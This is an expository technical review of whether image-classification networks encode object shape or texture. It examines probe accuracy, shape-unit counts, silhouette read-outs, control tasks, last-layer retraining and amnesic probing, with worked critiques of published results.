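Σ w(c) · (1/49) Σ h(c, p), where the inner sum runs over positions and the outer one over maps.

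The second formula is the first with all 49 positions in a map restricted to one shared weight. Every probe that is possible after the averaging is therefore also possible before it, but not the other way round. Suppose one map responds to long straight edges. Before the averaging, a probe can count an edge across the middle of the image as evidence for a knife and an edge along the bottom as evidence against. After the averaging, it can use only the total amount of straight edge in the image.

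Position may be unusually helpful for decoding shape from these images, because style transfer preserves the layout of each object photograph every time the photograph is reused. Decoding texture should depend less on position, since a texture's statistics stay the same across a region.

Averaging doesn't necessarily destroy shape information, since a feature map that responded to whole knives wherever they appeared would still indicate a knife after averaging. The drop in accuracy at this step therefore reflects how much of the decodable shape information depended on where the activations were. The averaging has no weights, so the network can't have learned this step, though training did determine the maps being averaged.

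AlexNet's fully connected layers do have learned weights, but training may not explain all of the shape information lost there either. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed networks with random weights. Their images included Navon figures, which are large letters made of many small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet classified both the large and small letters with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy fell through the fully connected layers. In an untrained ResNet-50, it was about 25% before global average pooling and slightly lower after it.

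So even in an untrained AlexNet, some shape information reaches the last convolutional layer, and some of it is lost afterwards. But in the untrained network's fully connected layers, both kinds of letter become harder to decode, whereas in the trained network shape becomes harder and texture becomes easier. This difference is probably an effect of ImageNet training, although the two studies used different images. Texture also becomes easier to decode towards the output in newer networks. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports that probes for texture class did best on the last of three layers in every network tested except iGPT, an image-generating model.

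Layers near the output are also smaller, which alone might make them harder to probe. Uselis and Oh tested this on the task of recognising small photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. When they compressed every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 numbers, an intermediate layer still gave 74.6% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for the last layer. This is evidence against size being the main cause, though the result might differ for shape.

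Probe accuracy can fall even when the information is still present. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, using greyscale pictures. In some models, a linear probe had trouble naming the object at the end of the image network but could do so again in the language model's layers. The information must have been there all along in a form that the probe's weighted sums couldn't extract. This possibility matters less at the last step of AlexNet and ResNet-50, because their final layer also computes weighted sums. If no weighted sum can extract an object's shape from the activations just before that layer, the layer can't use that shape to choose the label.

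### Learning shape from scratch

The probes don't show whether convolutional networks favour texture because of their architecture or because of what they learn from ImageNet. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights on images with conflicting shape and texture. They trained some networks to classify the shape and others the texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training images. If the architecture favoured texture, the networks should need more images or more training to learn shape.

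On cue-conflict images, AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn shape than texture, and both networks ended up more accurate on shape. This result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used the same kind of split as the probes, which made the test easier for shape than for texture. The textures in these images are also hard to recognise, even for people.

Navon figures allow a fairer comparison. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two differ only in scale. The dataset has 3,250 images, with the figures in five positions and tilted by up to 45 degrees. For the shape task, the test images contained small letters that had never appeared in training, and for the texture task they contained new large letters. The networks again learned shape at least as readily as texture, and AlexNet's accuracy on shape rose faster. (A third dataset used types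 of image damage, such as fog, as its textures. Even 5% of it was a lot of data, so it says little about how many examples the networks need.)

The shape tasks probably required more than small details. BagNet-17, a network that classifies from patches 17 pixels wide without using their arrangement, did worse on shape than on texture for both the cue-conflict images and the Navon figures. Ordinary convolutional networks can evidently learn to classify by shape when their training rewards it. This suggests that ImageNet and the training procedure are the main sources of texture bias, which fits the large effect of training on Stylized ImageNet.

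### Shape and category without a trained probe

In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) studied shape without training a probe. They used greyscale pictures of objects in which shape and category varied separately. Set A had 32 pictures, half of them animals, and each half contained both elongated "bars" and compact "blobs". Set B had 54 pictures, one for each combination of six categories (such as animals, tools and musical instruments) and nine types of shape.

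People arranged the pictures by similarity, once by shape and once by category. For every layer of four ImageNet networks, Zeman and colleagues calculated how different the activations were for each pair of pictures. They correlated these differences with those in people's arrangements. A high correlation with the shape judgements means that objects of similar shape produce similar activations. Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations to separate shape from category in set A, where people's judgements of the two overlapped.

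In most cases shape was detectable from the first layer. Category stayed at or below the threshold for statistical significance until the last few layers and was highest in the final one. The correlations in the final layer were:

| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
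| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Shape is still clearly present at the end of all four networks, sometimes more strongly than category. In set B, the correlation with shape rose through the network and then fell in the final layers to about where it began, while in set A it stayed fairly high. Zeman and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of shape in each set. Set B's shape types depend on which part of the image the object covers, while set A's distinction between bars and blobs is more abstract. Averaging discards positions but can preserve properties that don't depend on them, which is consistent with this explanation.

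Nothing was trained on these pictures, so repeated photographs can't explain the result. But the objects kept their own surfaces, so there was no foreign texture covering the image and competing with the shape cues. That may be why overall similarity reveals shape here but hardly does for ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images. "Category" may also include some texture, since animals often have fur or skin and tools don't. The study is better evidence that shape information is present near the output than that there is a category code free of visual features.

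### Vision transformers in 2026

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides the broadest evidence for newer networks. It covers 25 frozen vision transformers, some trained with ImageNet labels, some on images with captions and others on images alone. A linear probe classified each patch of a photograph as object or background, but did not identify the object.

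The probes were trained only on natural photographs, then tested on images that kept the same outlines but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. Unlike the probes on AlexNet and ResNet-50, these had no altered images in their training data to teach them to ignore texture. Most still worked well, and on several networks they lost no accuracy. But probes on most of the networks trained to classify ImageNet lost substantial accuracy, particularly on the plain colours. Probes on untrained transformers were much worse even on natural photographs.

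Shape information was usually easiest to decode around the middle of the network, and in some models it declined in later layers. Probes on the earliest layers did reasonably well on natural photographs but fell to about chance when the textures changed. They had relied on surface properties that correlate with objects, which a test on natural photographs alone would not have revealed.

The middle-layer probes also worked on randomly generated shapes that resemble no particular object, so they can't have depended on recognising the object first. Many were nearly perfect when background surrounded the shape on all sides. But finding the patches that belong to an object is a different task from telling a knife's outline from a bottle's. The probes on AlexNet and ResNet-50 have the opposite limitation. As *Shape or Texture* (2021) points out, one label per image can't show whether the activations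 mark out the object pixel by pixel.

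## Recovering silhouettes and counting shape units

A probe may need only the tip of the blade to identify a knife, so its success is weak evidence about how much of the outline the activations contain. *Shape or Texture* investigates how much they contain, defining shape as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, whatever the object's class. This is narrower than Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which includes the contours inside the silhouette. The researchers estimated how many units in a layer encode shape, then trained a small network to draw the silhouette from frozen activations.

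### Counting units with pairs of images

Counting shape units requires pairs of images that share either shape or texture but not both. The researchers took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with hand-outlined objects from 20 classes, and kept those with a single object. They used style transfer to repaint every photograph in the same five textures. A same-shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, and a same-texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in one texture.

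A unit that responds to horse outlines should be active for both versions of a horse photograph and inactive for both versions of a bicycle photograph, so its two activations will have a correlation ρ close to 1 over many same-shape pairs. A unit that responds to stripes will instead have a high correlation over same-texture pairs.

The correlation gives a lower bound on the mutual information (MI), which is how much the activation for one image reduces uncertainty about the activation for the other:

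MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 implies at least about 0.2 bits of information, and a correlation of 0.9 at least about 1.2 bits. This lower bound assumes that the unit's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It justifies using correlation as a measure of information, but the count of shape units uses the correlations themselves.

To get numbers of units, the method averages ρ over all N units in the layer, once for same-shape pairs (ρₛ) and once for same-texture pairs (ρₜ). A third score, fixed at 1, stands for everything else and is called the residual. A softmax then divides the layer among the three:

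shape units = N · exp(ρₛ) / (exp(ρₛ) + exp(ρₜ) + exp(1))

This version of the formula comes from Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*. It uses averages of correlations, whereas *Shape or Texture* describes sums. With sums over 2,048 units, the residual would account for practically the whole layer, so the published counts must come from averages.

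For the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method gives 349 shape units and 692 texture units out of 2,048. Training on Stylized ImageNet changes these counts to 536 and 477. Deeper networks have slightly more shape units (371 in ResNet-152). The share of shape units in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rises from 12.5% in the first of its five stages to 17.0% in the last. Training on Stylized ImageNet makes little difference to this share until the fourth stage, and most of its effect is in the fifth, where the share reaches 26.2%.

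In AlexNet, the shape share falls from 21.7% after the last convolutional layer to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer, while the texture share rises from 23.8% to 30.6%. Hermann and colleagues' probes showed the same pattern. The shape share doesn't fall this way in an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, which suggests that the decline depends on what the network learned and not only on its architecture.

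### What 276 shape units mean

The researchers also applied the count to BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that extract features only from small image patches. BagNet-9 has a receptive field 9 pixels wide, too small to contain the silhouette of almost any object in these photographs. They still counted 276 shape units in it, about four fifths as many as in the ordinary ResNet-50.

Most of the counted shape units come from the softmax, which can't give any factor a share of zero. If a layer's units responded at random, both correlations would be 0 and the formula would still give 434 shape units, more than it gives for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

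Running the formula backwards gives the average correlations behind the published counts:

| Network | Shape units | Texture units | Implied ρₛ | Implied ρₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| BagNet-33, ImageNet | 284 | 825 | −0.20 | 0.87 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |

The negative correlations follow from the way the pairs are made. The two images in a same-shape pair always have different textures, drawn from a set of five. If the first texture activates a unit more than average, the four remaining textures must on average activate it less. For a unit that responds to texture alone, this gives a correlation of exactly −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The method would count about 256 shape units in a layer made up entirely of such units, only 20 fewer than it counts in BagNet-9.

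Adding a quarter of ρₜ to ρₛ roughly corrects for this, assuming that photograph and texture contribute independently to a unit's activation. The photograph then accounts for about 1% of the variation in BagNet-9's activations, 10% in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 40% in the one trained on Stylized ImageNet. So the method does detect that BagNet-9 barely responds to whatever same-shape pairs have in common. But 276 is close to the count the method would give a network that didn't respond to it at all, and the counts make the differences between networks look much smaller than they are.

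They aren't counts of individual units either, because the formula uses only averages and can't distinguish a layer in which every unit responds weakly to shape from one in which a few units respond strongly. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced the method in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* to decide how many dimensions to give each concept in a second network that rearranges the activations of the first. They stress that concepts in the original network are spread over many units. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) apply the same formula to video in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, but they also count individual units, classifying each by whether its own correlations exceed 0.5. A unit can then count as encoding both factors or neither.

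Both images in a same-shape pair come from one photograph, so they share not only a silhouette but also the contours inside the object and much the same background layout. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information*, a follow-up by most of the same group, acknowledge that such a measure captures anything the two images have in common. "Shape units" are therefore units whose activations are preserved when the texture changes, whatever the reason.

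The count is better supported as a way of ranking networks. Across 624 ImageNet models, Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between cue-conflict shape bias and shape units as a fraction of shape and texture units combined. They also found that models with more shape units had fewer texture units (r = −0.91), which they interpret as competition between the two kinds of feature. Some of that trade-off is built into the method, because the shares must add up to 100% and a strong response to texture pushes ρₛ below zero.

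The count is still used, sometimes under a confusing name. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, call the shares "shape/texture bias", although the shares don't measure which cue a network chooses. The researchers tracked a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify small photographs, some deliberately mislabelled. Early in training, the shape share rose and fell with the test error. This relationship nearly disappeared on a dataset with more classes.

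### Drawing the silhouette

The second method in *Shape or Texture* tests whether an object's silhouette can be recovered from a network's activations. It freezes the network and trains a small read-out, with either one or three convolutional layers, on those activations to mark each pixel as object or background. A separate read-out has the harder task of naming each pixel's class, such as "horse" or "bicycle".

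The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions (the area they share divided by the area covered by at least one of them), averaged over the categories. For masks, the categories are object and background. A read-out that marked everything as background would score well above zero. If objects filled a quarter of the pixels, it would get 75 for the background and 0 for the object, an average of 37.5.

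The researchers compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with an untrained one and with one that they trained together with the read-out, end to end:

| ResNet-50 | Mask, one layer | Mask, three layers | Class labels, one layer | Class labels, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0 | 58.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 | 50.9 | 61.6 |
| Trained end to end | 80.2 | 82.2 | 62.7 | 68.1 |

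With a three-layer read-out, the frozen ImageNet network covers 90% of the gap between the untrained network and the one trained for the task, compared with 70% with a one-layer read-out. The larger read-out can combine activations from a wider neighbourhood, so it probably computes part of the silhouette itself. Even the one-layer result is impressive, since nobody had trained the network to locate anything.

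With one-layer read-outs, the mask scores for the five stages were 44.7, 52.7, 59.6, 70.8 and 70.6, while the class-label scores were 4.6, 6.4, 10.9, 33.9 and 50.9. The mask is as good after the fourth stage as after the fifth, but the fifth adds a lot of information about which object each pixel belongs to. A read-out using stages two to five together produced better masks (77.3) than one using the fifth alone, so the earlier stages must contain some detail that is missing or harder to extract in the fifth.

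The masks also become good early in training. After 10 of 90 epochs (passes through the training images), the read-out scored 77.1, compared with 58.0 for an untrained network and 79.4 at the end of training. About 89% of the improvement had therefore taken place by epoch 10. For class labels the figure is about 87%. The researchers give 97% for the masks, which is the score at epoch 10 divided by the final score, without subtracting the untrained network's score.

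The mask score on ordinary photographs can reflect texture as well as shape. A read-out can find a horse by marking every patch that looks like horsehair, and together the marked patches will form the horse's silhouette even if no activation represents its outline.

### Shape bias and the quality of the masks

If a high shape bias meant that a network had more information about silhouettes, a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet should give much better masks than a standard one. The researchers tested this with three-layer read-outs, first on ordinary photographs and then on stylised versions of them. The shape biases in this table are Islam and colleagues' later measurements:

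| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Mask, ordinary | Class labels, ordinary | Mask, stylised | Class labels, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.8% | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 79.8% | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 22.9% | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

On ordinary photographs, the network with by far the highest shape bias gives slightly worse masks and clearly worse class labels than the standard network. On stylised images it does better at both, but its class labels are still poor. Its read-out often finds much of the object but divides it among several classes. In one example, the network correctly labels a stylised image "bird", while the read-outs recover only part of the bird's silhouette and assign only part of it to the right class. The researchers conclude that a network can choose the correct shape label without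 encoding the whole silhouette.

A network that has learned to ignore texture lacks a useful cue for separating an object from its background in ordinary photographs, so its lower score on them doesn't show that it has less information about shape. On stylised images, it has the advantage of having trained on similar pictures. The read-outs apparently learned only from ordinary photographs, so the standard network's fall from 79.8 to 45.7 suggests that its read-out depended heavily on texture. A read-out trained on stylised images might have found more of the silhouette in the same activations.

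Shape bias is still a poor measure of silhouette information. An increase of 58 percentage points in shape bias came with slightly worse silhouette recovery on one set of images and moderately better recovery on the other.

Islam and colleagues provide a similar test for the unit count by adding a term to the training objective that rewards high correlation between the activations for two stylised versions of a photograph. In a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, this raised the share of shape units from 26.2% to 36.0%, or about 200 more units. With the network frozen and a one-layer read-out, the class-label score rose from 40.0 to 40.8. The standard ImageNet network scored 49.6 with a shape share of 17.0%. The extra units did little to help the read-out locate objects of each class, but these scores are for class labels on ordinary photographs, so they don't rule out better silhouettes.

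Masks taken from a network's own attention, without a trained read-out, don't consistently follow shape bias either. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared such masks in two sizes of a vision transformer called DeiT. Training on Stylized ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised the overlap from 29.2 to 37.5 in the larger network but lowered it from 32.2 to 29.4 in the smaller one. After this training, the larger network had a shape bias of 93%. Another version, trained partly to imitate a shape-biased ResNet-50, had a higher overlap of 42.4 but a shape bias of only 47%.

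### Keeping and removing shape units

*Shape or Texture* connects its two methods by ranking the units in the last stage by how much shape or texture information they carry. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the top units from one ranking and trained new read-outs on them. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the top texture units gave better masks and class labels than the top shape units. For the network trained on Stylized ImageNet, the shape units did better. The first result supports the suspicion that silhouettes recovered from ordinary photographs depend heavily on texture.

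In the other experiment, they set the top units to zero and applied the existing read-outs without retraining them. The scores after removing 300 of the 2,048 units were:

| Units removed | ImageNet, mask | ImageNet, class labels | Stylized ImageNet, mask | Stylized ImageNet, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape units | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture units | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
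| 300 residual units | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

The researchers emphasise that removing shape units hurts the shape-biased network more than the standard one. But the two drops in score aren't comparable, because the starting scores match the one-layer read-out for the standard network and the three-layer read-out for the shape-biased network.

Comparisons within each network are fairer, and they give little support to the claim. For class labels, removing shape units lowers the shape-biased network's score by only 2.1 points more than removing texture units does. For masks, contrary to what the researchers expected, removing texture units lowers the shape-biased network's score more than removing shape units does, and the opposite holds for the standard network. In several cases, removing residual units lowers scores almost as much. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the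 shape-biased network's mask score was lower with 200 shape units removed (57.3) than with 300.

Both experiments test only the read-outs. The researchers never passed the altered activations to the networks' own final layers, so they didn't measure whether either network depends on its shape units to classify images. They still write that the network trained on Stylized ImageNet relies more on these units, and that the residual factors matter less for image classification. Supporting those conclusions would require removing the units and measuring the classifier's own accuracy.

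### Silhouettes in vision transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* used probes to classify image patches as object or background, and their accuracy on images with altered textures varied by model. Guessing from location alone gets 79.8% of patches right, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. On BEiT-3-L, a large transformer trained on images and text before it learned the ImageNet classes, the probe got 98.1% on ordinary photographs and 98.6% on the altered ones. On AugReg-B, which was trained only on ImageNet labels, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 89.8%.

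A new probe trained on the altered images recovered the loss on AugReg-B and again reached 97.2%. So the usable information was there, and the first probe had missed it because ordinary photographs had taught it to use other cues. The standard ResNet-50's poor masks on stylised images could have the same explanation. (The altered images are somewhat easy, however. A rule that knows where the textures change and chooses a region by its area gets 94.4%.)

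An accurate mask doesn't require the network to represent how distant parts of the outline are arranged. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can predict from two patches' activations whether the patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that this signal weakens with the distance between the patches and levels off above zero. It is also weaker on large objects, and it separates two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes. A read-out could therefore assemble an accurate silhouette from many local decisions about which patches belong together.

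## What a successful probe proves

Linear probes can identify the object's shape in most cue-conflict images from the activations of AlexNet and ResNet-50. To conclude that these networks have learned shape, one also has to accept four claims:

1. The probe found the information in the activations and didn't just learn the task by itself.
2. The information is about shape, and not about something else that differs between knives and bottles.
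3. Training produced the information.
4. The network's own output depends on it.

Any of these can fail while others hold. For example, a probe can read shape from an untrained network, which has learned nothing.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a classifier, and with enough weights it can learn a task that has little to do with how the network represents images. The shape probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional maps has about 1.6 million weights (16 × 100,352) but was trained on only 716 images. It could probably fit any labels on those images, so only its accuracy on other images is evidence that the maps contain shape information.

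Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. In the real task, the probe used those numbers to predict the word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

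A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

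Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A probe decoded part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words. Similarly, a layer in an image network might seem to contain a lot of shape information because it makes individual photographs easy to recognise.

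For the cue-conflict images, a natural control task would give each of the 160 object photographs a random label from 1 to 16 and keep that label in every texture. With the split that Hermann and colleagues used, a probe that recognised every test photograph repeated from the training set would score about 77% on this task. If ResNet-50's shape probe scored 20%, most of its 66.2% on the real task would have to come from features that objects of the same class share, such as the shape common to knives. If it scored 60%, the real result would be weak evidence that the probe had found such shared features.

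*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because the control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task.

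This objection also applies to photographs. A high control score on the cue-conflict images would mean that the activations distinguish one object photograph from another despite the change of texture. The activations would then contain information about layout, but not necessarily about the category "knife".

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes with shuffled labels stayed at the baseline. On one two-way task, for example, they scored 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

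### Shape and its correlates

A control task can't show whether the probe uses shape or something correlated with it. Suppose the probe identifies knives by a sharp point and clocks by a curved edge. These fragments distinguish the classes, so the probe would be accurate on new photographs but not on the control task's random labels, and its selectivity would be high.

Four yes-or-no properties have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so in principle four well-chosen properties could separate all sixteen classes without error. These might be the presence of a long straight edge, a closed curve, a repeated grid and a thin leg. None of them describes how an object's parts fit together. A probe could also use the object's size or position, which style transfer preserves.

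Context is another possible correlate. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used an image editor to erase parts of photographs, such as a deer's antlers or the sea under a ship. It reports that vision networks may still encode the erased concept, presumably because the rest of the scene implies it. The object photographs behind the cue-conflict images had plain white backgrounds, so scenery is unlikely to explain the shape probes' success. But it could explain the success of probes in the many other experiments that use natural photographs.

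Experimenters can control for a suspected correlate by varying it independently of the label. Randomizing objects' positions and sizes controls for layout. Contour fragments are harder to control for, because the experimenter needs objects with the same fragments in different arrangements. Without such images, a shape probe could succeed using only local shape information.

### Shape information before and after training

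In *What shapes feature representations?*, probes identified the large letter in Navon figures from an untrained AlexNet far more often than chance. They could do this because an untrained network's random filters preserve information about the image. The paper also measured how training changes what probes can decode.

Besides Navon figures, the researchers used synthetic images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They tilted each shape and placed it at random. In untrained networks, colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three properties, with seven possible answers. Training made that property easier to decode, unless it was already at 100%. The other two became harder to decode, but probes still identified them more accurately than the chance rate of 14.3%.

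When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly learned the one that had been easier to decode before training. When shape and colour always went together, colour was nearly perfectly decodable after training. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was less decodable than it had been with random weights, even though it predicted the label perfectly. When shape and texture always went together, the networks favoured shape. Networks trained on ImageNet favour texture instead, but the textures here were artificial and there were only a few simple shapes.

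A property that predicted the label imperfectly was also usually no easier to decode after training than before. This was true of colour or texture when it was correlated with the target shape, and of shape when it was correlated with another target. Training made the correlated property slightly easier to decode only when it matched the target 90% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes a small network that received 32 zeros and ones instead of an image. One feature was easy to compute and predicted the label 80% of the time, while another required comparing input values and predicted it 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature, although it was less predictive. When the easy feature was highly predictive, even a nonlinear probe with more training data could not recover the hard one well.

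The usefulness of shape for classifying ImageNet images doesn't guarantee that a network will represent it. A successful probe also doesn't show that ImageNet training added shape information, because the probe's accuracy reflects both what random filters preserve and what training adds or removes. Running the same probe on the same cue-conflict images in an untrained copy of the network would help separate these effects.

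### Last-layer retraining

Even shape information that training did produce may have no effect on the label the network outputs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* studies a related case, in which a network learns a useful cue but gives too much weight to a spurious one, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

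The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Researchers usually report the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, because a network that relies on the background will fail on the mismatched ones.

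The researchers took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and trained it on versions of this dataset. They tested it on the usual composites and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, land or water background | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
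| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without mismatches gets only 38.4% on the worst group, yet it recognises birds on a grey background about as well as the network with balanced training. It therefore has the information about the bird and can use it, but the background outweighs it. The paper also reports that the scores for a composite are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the toy classifier that decides by s + t.

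(A low worst-group score doesn't by itself prove that a network learned the background as a cue. The network that trained only on grey backgrounds scored 75.2%, about the same as the one with 95% matches. Unfamiliar scenery may simply get in the way.)

The researchers retrained only the final layer to correct the weighting, as they did with Stylized ImageNet. This time they used a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common, and a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps with typical images. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and blond men make up 1% of the training photographs. Accuracy on the worst group there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, a method that retrains the whole network to do well on the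 worst group, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9% on the same two tasks.

ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so the bird features may have come from the earlier training. But the researchers found something similar in networks without that training. They placed a picture of a 0 or 1 above a picture from a harder pair of classes, such as coat and dress. When the top digit always predicted the label in training, the network got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear classifier on its last convolutional features could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. The researchers conclude that the feature suppression described in *What shapes feature representations?* is real but that many practical networks learn the relevant features well.

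A new final layer is itself a linear probe trained to predict the class. Its success shows that another set of final weights could use the information, but the original weights may not. The test on grey backgrounds is better evidence of whether they do. The equivalent for shape would be a test on images without useful texture, but the difficulty, again, is that such images are unlike those the network was trained on.

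Retraining the last layer doesn't remove the spurious cue's influence either. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far a network's predictions remained from those it would make without the background. On Waterbirds, this gap was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.61 with last-layer retraining. Replacing activations partway through the network reduced it to 0.14.

### Removing information from the activations

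The most direct way to find out whether a network depends on some information is to take it away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT, a language network that predicts words and represents each one by 768 numbers. Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If w is a direction that the probe uses, they remove it from every list of activations h:

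h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

The altered activations no longer vary along w. The researchers then train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word. Because removing any directions might do damage, they remove the same number of random directions in a separate comparison.

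BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
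| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% by guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Part of speech was about as easy to decode, and removing it did a great deal of harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the harm done by removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result is enough to show that decodable information is not always used.

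The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Removing them left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as destructive. As another control, Elazar and colleagues give the network the true value of the missing property and retrain its output layer. For part of speech, this restored all or nearly all of the accuracy, and sometimes more, but for grammatical relations it restored only 73.8%, so the removal had also deleted other information.

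The information a network relies on can also change with its input. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. These drops were small, but slightly larger than those from random removal. Similarly, an image classifier might rely on shape in ordinary photographs but not in cue-conflict images, so a removal test for shape should use both.

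A removal test can miss shape information that a network uses. Suppose that a network's last layer has two units. Unit A outputs 3t + s and unit B outputs 3t, where t is +1 or −1 for texture and s is +1 or −1 for shape. The network decides by the sum, 6t + s. A probe can read the shape perfectly by subtracting B from A. Removing that direction replaces both activations with their average, 3t + s/2, which leaves the sum unchanged. This result suggests that the network doesn't use shape, but on an image without texture (t = 0), shape alone decides the label.

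Some shape information has survived, and a second probe could still do better than chance. A cut-off at 3, for example, would classify three of the four combinations of shape and texture correctly. But removing that probe's direction as well would also remove the texture information, leaving nothing. The network would then fail completely, and someone who looked only at its accuracy might blame the loss of shape.

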